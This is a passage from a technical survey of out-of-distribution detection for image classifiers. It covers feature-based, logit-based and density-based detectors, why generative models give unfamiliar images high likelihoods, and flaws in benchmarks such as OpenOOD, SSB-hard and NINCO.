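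Combining the layers requires a weight for each, which developers usually fit using examples of what the detector should reject. Lee and colleagues reported good results without real OOD examples, but the choice of examples can matter a great deal. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, applied the method to a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. The AUROC for detecting photographs of scenes was 99% when they fitted the weights on other such photographs, but 3% when they fitted them on house numbers, meaning the detector nearly always rated the scenes as more familiar than the ID images. According to Müller and Hein, researchers now generally use only the last features before the logits.

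### Mahalanobis++

The simplified version still gave uneven results across classifiers. One ImageNet classifier with 87.1% accuracy had an FPR@95 of 58.2% on a cleaned set of OOD photographs, while another with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR@95 of 31.3%. Müller and Hein traced the difference to the length of the feature vector, the square root of the sum of its squared values. In a Gaussian cloud with this many dimensions, nearly all vectors should have about the same length. In the first classifier, the lengths varied widely between and within classes.

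In that network, images with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were ID or OOD. Single-colour images often produce weak activations and therefore short vectors, so the detector could classify a black square as ID.

Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the averages, the covariance and the distances. This lowered FPR@95 from 58.2% to 31.3% for the first network. Over 44 networks and five OOD datasets, the average FPR@95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, the lowest of the methods they compared. Three networks did not improve, and two of these came from a training recipe that already kept the lengths even. On a network derived from CLIP, an image-text model described below, the old version failed 14 of 17 tests with simple artificial images, while the new one failed none.

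Both versions need one pass through the labelled training data. After that, the developer can discard the images and keep only the class averages and the covariance matrix.

### Nearest neighbours

If the features of boat photographs form two clumps, one for boats at sea and one for boats in dry dock, their average lies in the empty space between. A Mahalanobis detector would score an input there as perfectly typical. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) avoids assumptions about the shape of a class by comparing each input with individual training images. A statistical test on the features of those images had rejected the Gaussian assumption behind the Mahalanobis detector.

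The method stores the features of all training images, each divided by its length. It treats a new input in the same way, measures its distance to every stored vector and takes the *k*-th smallest:

score = −(distance to the *k*-th nearest training image)

Sun and colleagues used *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10 and *k* = 1,000 for ImageNet. With *k* above 1, a single odd training image cannot make a strange input look familiar. A small distance to the *k*-th neighbour means many training images lie close by, so the score roughly measures how densely they fill that part of the feature space.

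Dividing by the length was essential here too, since FPR@95 on ImageNet was 61 points higher without it. Long vectors can lie far apart even if they point in similar directions. The ID images had longer feature vectors than the OOD images, so the ID images ended up with large distances.

Storing 2,048 features for each of a million ImageNet images takes about 8 gigabytes at four bytes per number. But a random 1% of the images worked about as well, with an FPR@95 of 54.3% against 54.7% for the full set. The full search took 10.3 milliseconds per image, including the classification, compared with 7.0 for MSP and 35.8 for the Mahalanobis detector. Changing the training loss made more difference than changing the size of the stored set. When Sun and colleagues trained the network with a loss that pulls images of the same class together, FPR@95 fell to 38.5%.

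Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, see stored features as a burden because they need maintenance as the data change. They group similar training images and record only the lowest and highest value of each feature in each group. If a group's values for a feature run from 0.1 to 0.6, a new input with a value of 0.9 for that feature gets one violation. The score is the number of violations for the best-fitting group of the predicted class.

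Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, go further and store little more than the main direction of each class's training features. Their score estimates how much a new input would add to the diversity of each class, and gives more weight to classes to which the network assigns higher probability. The computation grows in proportion to the number of features, whereas for Mahalanobis distance it grows with the square of that number.

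### ViM and ReAct

Feature scores and logit scores fail on different images. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that feature scores did well on close-ups of textures but worse on photographs of plants and animals, where detection depends on fine differences between classes. They combined feature and logit information by adding an invented class to the classifier.

The features of training images vary mostly along a limited number of directions. ViM finds these directions and splits the features of each new input into a part that they can account for and a remainder, the residual. The length of the residual, multiplied by a constant α, becomes the logit of the invented class. Wang and colleagues choose α so that on training images this "virtual" logit is on average as large as the largest real one. The score is the softmax value of the invented class:

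ViM = exp(virtual logit) / (exp(virtual logit) + sum of exp(logit *j*) over all real classes *j*)

A high ViM score indicates an unusual input. If the classifier's own logits are 5, 1 and 0, a virtual logit of 3 gives a score of 0.12, and a virtual logit of 6 gives 0.73. Wang and colleagues show that the score ranks inputs in the same order as the virtual logit plus the energy. ViM is therefore the energy score with a correction for features that point in unusual directions.

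ViM needs a sample of training features to find the main directions and α, but no OOD examples. For each input, it adds about as much computation as the network's final layer. Müller and Hein describe ViM as the best earlier method in their comparison, with an FPR@95 about 7 points higher than that of Mahalanobis++.

ReAct, from 2021, changes the features before the network computes its logits. As Sun and colleagues explain, OOD inputs can produce extremely high values in a few features, and these can push up a logit by themselves. ReAct limits every feature to a maximum *c*:

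new feature = min(old feature, *c*)

Capping features at *c* = 3 turns 1, 2 and 9 into 1, 2 and 3. If a class's logit is the sum of the three features, it drops from 12 to 6. An ID input with features of 2, 2 and 3 keeps its logit of 7, which is now the higher of the two. The detector then usually computes the energy from the new logits.

This adds almost no computation and can be combined with other scores. Sun and colleagues added it to their nearest-neighbour detector and reduced FPR@95 on ImageNet from 38.5% to 26.5%. But it depends on OOD inputs having such extreme values. In Müller and Hein's tests, it reduced the energy score's FPR@95 from 35.5% to 30.9% on one modern transformer, but made the score slightly worse on a ResNet-50 where it was already close to useless.

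### Training with outliers

If developers can retrain the network, they can show it images that belong to none of its classes. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich called this outlier exposure. For a classifier with *K* classes, the loss is

loss = average over ID images of [−log *p*(correct class)] + λ × average over outliers of [−(1/*K*) × sum of log *p*(class *j*) over all classes *j*]

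The first term is the ordinary training loss, which is small if the network gives the correct class a high softmax value. The second term is smallest if the network gives every class the same value, 1/*K*, for an outlier. With three classes, an outlier with softmax values of one third each contributes 1.10, while one with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 contributes 3.08. The weight λ sets how much the outliers count. After training, the detector can use MSP as before.

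Liu and colleagues replaced the outlier part of the loss with a penalty on energy. ID images are penalized when their energy is above one limit, and outliers when their energy is below another. The penalty is the squared distance from the limit. It directly controls the level of the logits during training, which the ordinary loss does not.

They compared the two methods using images from a huge collection scraped from the web as outliers, after removing any that also appeared in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The average FPR@95 over six OOD datasets was:

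| Training data | MSP, ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Energy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.0% | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.4% | 58.1% | 47.6% |

The classifiers' accuracy on ID images barely changed.

These are very large gains, at least on CIFAR-10, but they depend on the outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that energy training ideally gives a result equivalent to that of a two-class classifier trained to separate the ID images from the training outliers. There is no particular reason to expect such a classifier to be right about inputs that resemble neither. A broad collection of web images probably covers most of what the usual test sets contain, but a hospital or a factory may have no comparable collection. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid the need for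 one by making outliers from the training images with simple transformations. They treat these outliers as lying on the edge of the training distribution, between ID and OOD.

### Comparing an image with class names

OpenAI trained CLIP on a very large number of images and their captions. The model converts images and text into vectors of the same length, so that the vectors for an image and a fitting description point in similar directions. A user can turn CLIP into a classifier without further training by listing the class names.

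Maximum Concept Matching (2022) turns this classifier into a detector. It converts the image and each class name into vectors, then computes the cosine similarity between the image vector and each class-name vector. This similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. According to *In or Out?* (2023), the method then applies softmax to the similarities and uses the largest resulting value as the score.

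Suppose a photograph of a dog has similarities of 0.30 to "dog", 0.20 to "cat" and 0.18 to "truck", which give it a score of 0.358. A photograph of a teapot, with similarities of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18 to the same labels, scores 0.337. Both scores are close to one third because the similarities differ so little, but detection only requires the dog to score higher than the teapot.

The method needs ID images only to set the threshold. The text vectors are computed once, so most of the computation is running CLIP on each image. Here, "out-of-distribution" means outside the user's list of classes. The teapot is OOD only because the user left it off that list, although CLIP has probably seen thousands of teapots in training. The method therefore targets semantic shift, and it depends on how well the class names describe what the user has in mind.

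### One score for several kinds of failure

Users rarely care whether a bad answer comes from an unfamiliar input, an attack or an ordinary mistake. Capelli and colleagues designed a single score for all three, MACS (Multi-layer Analysis for Confidence Scoring). It is based on how the network arrives at its answer, layer by layer.

For each chosen layer, MACS compresses the activations into a short list of numbers and clusters the training images by these numbers. It then counts the labels in each cluster. If 70% of the images in a cluster are dogs, a new image that clearly belongs to that cluster gets 70% for "dog" at that layer. The results form a table with one row per class and one column per chosen layer. MACS also builds a typical table for each class from training images that the network classified correctly with high confidence. The score is the cosine similarity between the new image's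 table and the typical table for its predicted class. The network may confidently classify an altered image as "gibbon" even though its earlier layers favored "panda", and the score would then be low.

Capelli and colleagues tested MACS on CIFAR-100 with a threshold that accepts 95% of the correctly classified ID images. For a vision transformer, the detectors wrongly accepted these shares of the other inputs:

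| Inputs | MACS | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| ID images the network misclassified | 55% | 57% |
| House numbers | 34% | 34% |
| Photographs of scenes | 40% | 49% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack (small changes, low confidence) | 30% | 30% |
| Projected gradient descent attack (high confidence) | 53% | 71% |

The clearest advantage over MSP is against attacks that make the network confidently wrong, which MSP almost inevitably misses because it uses the network's confidence as its score. For ordinary errors, MSP still had the higher AUROC, 90% against 87%. With an older network, VGG16, MSP was also clearly better at detecting the low-confidence attacks.

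MACS can be prepared without OOD or altered images. It roughly doubles the time per image for the transformer and nearly quadruples it for VGG16. It accepted more than half of the transformer's ordinary errors, and Capelli and colleagues tested it with standard attacks designed to fool the classifier but not the detector.

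## Can a model of the data recognise unfamiliar inputs?

The detectors described so far depend on a classifier, which keeps only the information it needs to separate its classes. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) imagine an extreme case in which a classifier gets every label right by looking only at the first pixel, so any image with a suitable first pixel would pass as familiar. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed a detector that avoids this weakness by learning the probability density of the training data, p(x), and rejecting inputs where the density is low.

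The density at a point is the amount of probability near it per unit of volume. A generative model, a network that can usually also produce new images, assigns a density to each image. Developers train it without labels to make the average log density of the training images as high as possible. The total probability is fixed at one, so raising the density in one place lowers it elsewhere. Images unlike the training data therefore seemed likely to get low densities.

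### House numbers score higher than the training images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this expectation on three kinds of generative model:

- PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the resulting probabilities.
- Glow, a flow, reversibly transforms an image into numbers that should look like Gaussian noise. The image's density is the density of that noise, multiplied by a factor for how much the transformation stretches the space around the image.
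- A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, which gives an approximate density.

After training on CIFAR-10, all three models gave higher densities to images of house numbers from a collection called SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. Glow averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on house numbers. Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of about 2³³⁰⁰ in density.

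Models trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. The reverse of the CIFAR-10 result did not hold, as a Glow trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 images. Stopping the training early would not have helped, and averaging five Glows did not help either. Images of a single colour received the highest densities, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

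Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that its pixel values have roughly the same averages but vary less. Moving the pixels of either dataset towards mid-grey raised its density. Deep networks may not be necessary for the effect. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted an ordinary multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 2% on SVHN, far worse than guessing. However, Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, reported an AUROC of 100% with a Gaussian on the same pair, and it is unclear why the two results differ.

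Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the preference for simple images with a standard identity. For data from any distribution Q,

average log density under the model = −(mismatch between Q and the model) − (entropy of Q)

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model fits Q perfectly. Entropy measures how varied and unpredictable the data are. Both are given here in nats, the unit of natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If house numbers have 3,000 nats less entropy than CIFAR-10 images but 1,000 nats more mismatch with the model, their average log density is still 2,000 nats higher.

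### High density without high probability

In many dimensions, the points of highest density can be points that almost never occur. Take a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, in which every coordinate independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. At distance *r* from the centre,

log p(x) = −(3,072/2) × log(2π) − *r*²/2

The density is highest at the centre, where *r* = 0. But *r*² is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so its mean is 3,072 and its standard deviation is about 78. Nearly every sample therefore lies close to 55.4 from the centre. A sample's log density is on average 1,536 nats lower than the centre's, with a standard deviation of about 39.

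Samples almost never fall near the centre because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2³⁰⁷², and the higher density near the centre is far too small to make up for this. If the coordinates were pixels, the samples would look like television static and the centre would be a plain grey image. A detector that rejects only low-density inputs would accept the grey image, because it has the highest density of all.

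The thin shell that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. More generally, it is the set of points whose log density is close to its average under the distribution. On this account, house numbers could lie in a region that has high density under the CIFAR-10 distribution but negligible volume, which would also explain why models trained on CIFAR-10 don't generate house numbers.

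### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a problem that arises even in one dimension and with a perfect model. The same object can be described in different coordinates. If the change from one description to another is reversible, no information is lost, so they argue that it should not affect which objects count as anomalous. It does affect the density, because stretching an interval spreads its probability more thinly:

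density of f(x) = density of x / |f′(x)|

Suppose a measurement x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. A technician could record x itself, its square or its fourth power:

| Recorded value | Density for the object with x = 0.1 | Density for the object with x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

A density detector would reject the first object before the second if it used x, reverse that order if it used x⁴, and be unable to rank them if it used x². Checking for typicality doesn't help with x² either, because every point then has exactly the average log density. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking. In two or more dimensions, such a change can swap the densities of a normal and an anomalous point without changing the overall distribution.

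There is no general reason why low density in pixel coordinates should mean that an input is unfamiliar, since pixel values depend partly on camera settings, processing and resizing. These coordinates may still happen to suit a particular task, and nobody chooses them to defeat a detector.

### Repairs and their assumptions

Likelihood ratios solve the coordinate problem by dividing one density by another. (In this literature, "likelihood" usually means the density that a model gives an input.) A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same |f′(x)|, which cancels in the ratio. If the second density in the example is uniform in x, the ratios are 0.2 and 1.8 in all three rows. However, somebody has to choose the second density, which amounts to guessing how unfamiliar inputs are distributed.

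Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, obtained it by training a second model on corrupted copies of the training data, usually with 10% to 20% of the values replaced at random. The corruption destroys objects but leaves general properties, such as how much of the picture is empty. The score is

log p(x) − log p_background(x)

This raised the AUROC for house numbers from 9.5% to 93.1% with a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. With a model trained on clothing, it rose from 8.9% to 99.4% for handwritten digits, whose high densities had come mostly from their many black pixels. The gain was smaller on DNA fragments from bacteria missing from the training data, where AUROC rose from 62.6% to 75.5%. The method assumes that an input consists of independent background and content, and that both models capture the background equally well. The corruption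 rate also needs tuning, and Ren and colleagues used other OOD data to do this.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy of the incoming data cancels, on average, in a likelihood ratio. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, go further and call the ratio a principled detection method, not just a fix for one that failed.

Typicality tests reject an input if its log density is too far from the training average in either direction. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed one in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). It solved many of the hard cases from their earlier work, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models. The test also misses unfamiliar inputs whose log density is close to the training average.

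Wang and colleagues compared such a two-sided test with plain density, with a likelihood ratio that uses an image compressor as the background model, and with their own "white noise" test. Theirs examines the errors an autoregressive model makes when it predicts each pixel. On familiar images these errors should be uncorrelated, and the test assumes that unfamiliar images leave a pattern in them. The AUROCs were:

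| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Plain density | Two-sided test | Ratio to compressor | White noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 88% | 77% | 86% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 16% | 69% | 86% | 83% |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 82% | 84% | 99% | 85% |
| Faces | House numbers | 15% | 78% | 100% | 93% |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 28% | 55% | 39% | 85% |
| TinyImageNet | House numbers | 5% | 93% | 56% | 62% |

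Each repair works in some cases where plain density fails, but none is best in every case. The two-sided test, for example, lost 11 points on faces, which plain density had handled well.

Ensemble methods can detect unfamiliar inputs if the log densities from separately trained models vary more on those inputs, as Choi and colleagues assumed. They trained five models independently and scored each input by the average of its log densities minus their variance. With three models, for example, an image with log densities of 10, 11 and 12 scores 11 − 0.7 = 10.3, while one with 10, 14 and 18 scores only 14 − 10.7 = 3.3, despite its higher average.

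They were puzzled that the method worked well in their tests. On simulated Gaussian data, the score was still highest at the centre, so it should not have been able to identify atypical points. They did find that the distance from the centre varied more between Glow models for house numbers and faces than for CIFAR-10 images. But this variation isn't guaranteed. When Ren and colleagues applied the same score to five models trained on clothing, its AUROC on handwritten digits was only 22.1%.

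### Is the model to blame?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, think the models estimate the density of the house numbers incorrectly. They find it reasonable to assume that the process behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number. If so, the true density of house numbers under that process is zero, and a perfect model would separate the two collections perfectly. Changing the coordinates would make no difference, since it cannot make a zero density positive.

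They also show how small the error could be. Suppose there are a million possible familiar images, all equally likely, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones with a true probability of zero. A model that wrongly moves 1% of the probability to the unfamiliar images gives each of them 0.01/10,000 = 0.000001. Each familiar image gets 0.99/1,000,000 = 0.00000099, which is slightly less, so the detector ranks every unfamiliar image above every familiar one. Yet the average log probability of familiar images has fallen by only 0.01, and 99% of the images the model generates are still familiar. With only 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% of the probability would be enough. Something similar could happen with house numbers, because there are far fewer smooth images than textured ones.

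Further support comes from an experiment in which PixelCNN++ was trained to give particular unfamiliar images lower densities and still gave familiar images high ones. The network can therefore represent a better solution than the one ordinary training finds.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether the true distributions overlap. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that they are completely separate, since adding any Gaussian noise to the images, however slight, makes each density positive everywhere. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem take a middle position. They think entropy matters, but if the distributions don't overlap, a perfect model would give house numbers an average log density of minus infinity. Actual models don't do this, so poor fit may well be part of the problem.

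Zhang and colleagues argue that typicality is an arbitrary standard. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, a long run of tosses will almost certainly be about three-quarters heads, and the sequences with that proportion form the typical set. The most probable single sequence, all heads, is not in it. But replacing one typical sequence with all heads gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability, and judged by this new set, the replaced sequence would be the anomaly.

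### What detection needs besides p(x)

Li and colleagues, who also argue that detectors built on classifiers have the wrong objective, object to p(x) itself. A detector should estimate the probability that an input is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the quantity that matters for this is

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

A generative model of the training data supplies only the denominator of the ratio of OOD density to ID density. In their example, ID data follow N(0,1) and OOD data follow N(2,1), bell curves with variance 1 centred on 0 and 2. The ratio is exp(2x − 2), which rises steadily with x. An input at −3 should be accepted because, although very rare among ID data, it is even rarer among OOD data. An input at 2 is about seven times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the ID distribution. But a density detector rejects −3 before 2, because −3 is further from 0 and so has a lower ID density.

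The correct density model, centred on 0, has an AUROC of 85.5% here. A model centred on −10 would describe the ID data terribly, but its AUROC is 92.1%, the best possible in this example. Almost every input lies to the right of −10, so this model gives larger values of x lower densities and ranks the inputs almost exactly as the ratio does. It would have done very badly if the OOD data had been centred on −2. The example doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, because it depends on the ID and OOD distributions overlapping and their argument is about distributions that don't overlap.

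Experiments with real images also found that a better density model can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The worst density models detected poorly, but beyond a certain point AUROC fell as the models fitted faces better. They then gradually replaced the covariance in the Mahalanobis detector's Gaussian model of ImageNet features with a much cruder one. Detection of unfamiliar photographs improved steadily as the fit worsened. Neither result rules out estimation error, since a model can fit familiar images better and still assign the wrong density to unfamiliar ones.

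Newer generative models can fail too. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to images, and its error gives an approximate bound on the log density. Li and colleagues used the error of a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet as a detection score. The score worked reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals from another collection but failed badly on close-ups of textures. The model often reconstructed noisy textures accurately, even though it had never trained on them.

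Even an accurate density may capture distinctions that don't matter to the user. Suppose half the images in a collection show dogs, from 1,000 equally common breeds, and half show cats, from 10 equally common breeds. Each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the images and each cat breed 5%, so a model that captures breeds assigns any dog a probability 100 times lower than any cat. A model with only two categories, "dog" and "cat", would be more useful to someone who wants to detect other species, but useless to someone who wants to detect new breeds.

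## How far can benchmark scores be trusted?

The detection scores in the previous sections come from benchmarks, fixed collections of images on which researchers compare detectors. To build one, they use the test images of a classification dataset as ID inputs and images from other datasets as OOD inputs. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything a classifier was not trained on, so the other datasets have to stand in for it.

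### The design of OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and found little agreement on which datasets to use for OOD images. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, specifies them. For ImageNet, the ID test set is 45,000 of the 50,000 validation images. The near-OOD images come from SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-checked images. The far-OOD images are plants from iNaturalist, close-ups of textures, and varied photographs from OpenImage-O.

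Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on images from each OOD dataset they tested, which makes results too optimistic. OpenOOD tunes on separate images. For ImageNet, it uses 5,000 validation images that are not used for testing and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, though some tuning and test images still come from the same source. Zhang and colleagues also keep the classes in any training outliers separate from the test classes. In OpenOOD's first version these classes overlapped, so detection meant recognising classes the network had already seen.

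### No method wins everywhere

OpenOOD v1.5 covers nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. These are some of its AUROCs, with a small ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
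| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH, which removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest, did best on ImageNet but was far worse than MSP on CIFAR-10. Even on ImageNet, it beat MSP by only about 2 points on near-OOD images, compared with more than 10 on far-OOD images. The highest ImageNet scores, 82.2% near and 96.1% far, came from combining ASH with a classifier trained on distorted copies of its training images.

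The ranking of detection methods also changes with the classifier and the OOD dataset. ASH and ReAct performed much worse when Zhang and colleagues applied them to transformers. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that ViM has a higher AUROC than MSP on textures (98.0% against 82.4%) but a lower one on SSB-hard (65.5% against 72.1%). Outlier exposure had the best near-OOD score on CIFAR-100, 88.3%, partly because its training outliers resembled one of the test sets. Several methods that use no outliers did better on far-OOD images, which the training outliers did not resemble.

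The latest announcement on OpenOOD's online leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), dates from June 2023. More recent figures come from individual papers. The MSP averages in *Mining the Shadows* (2026), 83.34% near and 90.13% far, are identical to OpenOOD's for a 200-class version of ImageNet, so new methods can be compared directly with old ones on that dataset. Other papers use different classifiers. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports 85.0% near and 91.9% far on ImageNet for the GEN score combined with the paper's own add-on signal. With the same classifier, the energy score has a far-OOD AUROC of 52.6%, little better than guessing, compared with 89.5% in OpenOOD.

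A better classifier can matter more than a better detector. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.7% on SSB-hard and 96.7% on NINCO using EVA02-L, a large classifier with much more training data, and the best of 21 detectors for each dataset. However, EVA02-L had also trained on labelled images from ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard, so it had probably already seen some of the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

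### Blurred and restyled images

In the standard test, the ID images are ordinary photographs. Full-spectrum testing adds altered images of the known classes, which the detector must also accept. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues add images with blur, noise and other corruptions, images in other styles, and a set of newly collected photographs.

MSP's near-OOD AUROC dropped from 76.0% to 60.8%, and its far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 72.3%. Most other methods lost more than 10 points on near-OOD images. The best near-OOD result in the full-spectrum test was 69.7%.

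These drops suggest that detectors respond to image style and quality as well as to new classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), which introduced the test, reports an extreme example from an older benchmark with handwritten digits as the ID data. A score based only on simple image statistics from the network's early layers was nearly perfect on that benchmark and beat all previous methods. So a detector could do very well there without recognising what an image showed.

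Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to remove such clues. They selected 31,807 images of 637 new classes from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected by the same process as ImageNet's. On OpenImage-O, the maximum logit, ViM and a version of ASH had beaten MSP by 3.3, 4.3 and 5.5 points of AUROC, averaged over 13 classifiers. On the new dataset, the differences were 0.7, 0 and −0.3 points. They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier was still 98% confident in the right label, but the photograph's ViM score now ranked it as more familiar than only 62% of the new-class images, down from 99%.

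A low full-spectrum score is not always bad for the user, though. The test counts rejecting a blurred ID image as a mistake even if the classifier would have mislabelled it, and the ResNet-50 labelled only 54.4% of the full-spectrum ID images correctly, compared with 76.2% of the ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues also ran a test in which the detector should accept an image only if its label is correct. MSP beat all eight other methods in every version of this test. Yang and colleagues found that the maximum logit's small advantage on new classes came from giving higher scores to misclassified ID images, but a user worried about errors needs those images to get lower scores.

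### Known objects in OOD images

An image from an OOD dataset may show an object from the classes the classifier was trained on. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD datasets for ImageNet. Leaving out unclear cases, they found objects from ImageNet's classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, a collection of scenes, and 57.0% of those from Species, a collection of wildlife photographs. They found them in 41.6% of the images from SSB-hard and 25.6% of those from textures, but only 4.9% for OpenImage-O and 2.5% for the iNaturalist plants. Sometimes a whole class overlapped, such as "hayfield" with ImageNet's "hay". In other images the ImageNet object was incidental, such as oranges behind a fruit bat.

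A classifier that recognises the oranges may be rightly confident, but the benchmark counts accepting the image as a mistake. A weaker classifier that misses them gets credit for rejecting the image. With a vision transformer, removing such images from the Species sample lowered FPR@95 by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance. The contaminated images had made both detectors look worse than they were and hidden part of the difference between them.

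SSB-hard still supplies half of OpenOOD's near-OOD average for ImageNet. If 41.6% of its images scored like ordinary ID images, a detector that separated the rest perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.584 × 100% + 0.416 × 50%, or about 79%. EVA02-L reaches 92.7%, probably in part by scoring images that contain known objects as unfamiliar. It is debatable whether that is a mistake when the object is a small part of the picture.

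Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein created NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", as a clean alternative. They checked every image themselves and discarded ambiguous ones. The dataset has 64 classes, and detectors' performance varies widely between them. Their best detector, a vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance, wrongly accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which resemble ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it often confused with bagels. They recommend publishing the results for each class, because an average can hide such failures.

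### A familiar class labelled as new

Mistakes in choosing the OOD classes can make a detector look worse than guessing. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured an AUROC of 32.6% for a detector on a collection of scanned documents. The test treated memos as OOD, but the data used to train the classifier and fit the detector included memos, so the detector correctly rated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the classifier, the same detector had an AUROC of 91.1%.

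Balachandran then developed a check for such leaks that doesn't require retraining. It compares ordinary detectors, fitted only to ID data, with a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both ID and supposed OOD inputs. If a class has leaked, the network has learned to recognise it, so the simple classifier should separate it from the ID data almost perfectly, while the ordinary detectors should do badly. The check flags a leak when the simple classifier's AUROC is at least 95% and the best ordinary detector's is below 65%. It caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean tests.

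Of 24 standard pairings of a classifier with an OOD dataset, the check flagged one, a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10 images. There was no leak. The two datasets are hard to separate because CIFAR-100's narrower classes cover much of what CIFAR-10's broad classes contain. This kind of leak therefore doesn't seem to explain the low near-OOD scores on common small benchmarks. Balachandran did not check the ImageNet benchmarks.

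### Recognising the dataset instead of its novelty

When a developer fits a detector on half of the texture images and tests it on the other half, a high score shows that the detector has not just memorised individual images, but it may have learned what is peculiar to that dataset. To measure how much this matters, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted the same kind of detector in two ways and tested both versions on the same half of an OOD dataset. They fitted the usual version on the other half of that dataset and the held-out version on the other OOD datasets.

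The AUROCs, averaged over 11 ImageNet classifiers and 6 CIFAR-100 classifiers, were:

| What Lee and Kang fitted | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Weights for 13 summary measurements | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Weights for all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On ImageNet, fitting weights for all the features seemed to add 9.8 points, but the gain fell to 2.5 on a new test dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points became a loss of 6.1. Lee and Kang also tried choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's tuning data, as many papers do, and found no inflation. Tuning on that data therefore seems safe for a detector with one setting, but not for one with many fitted weights.

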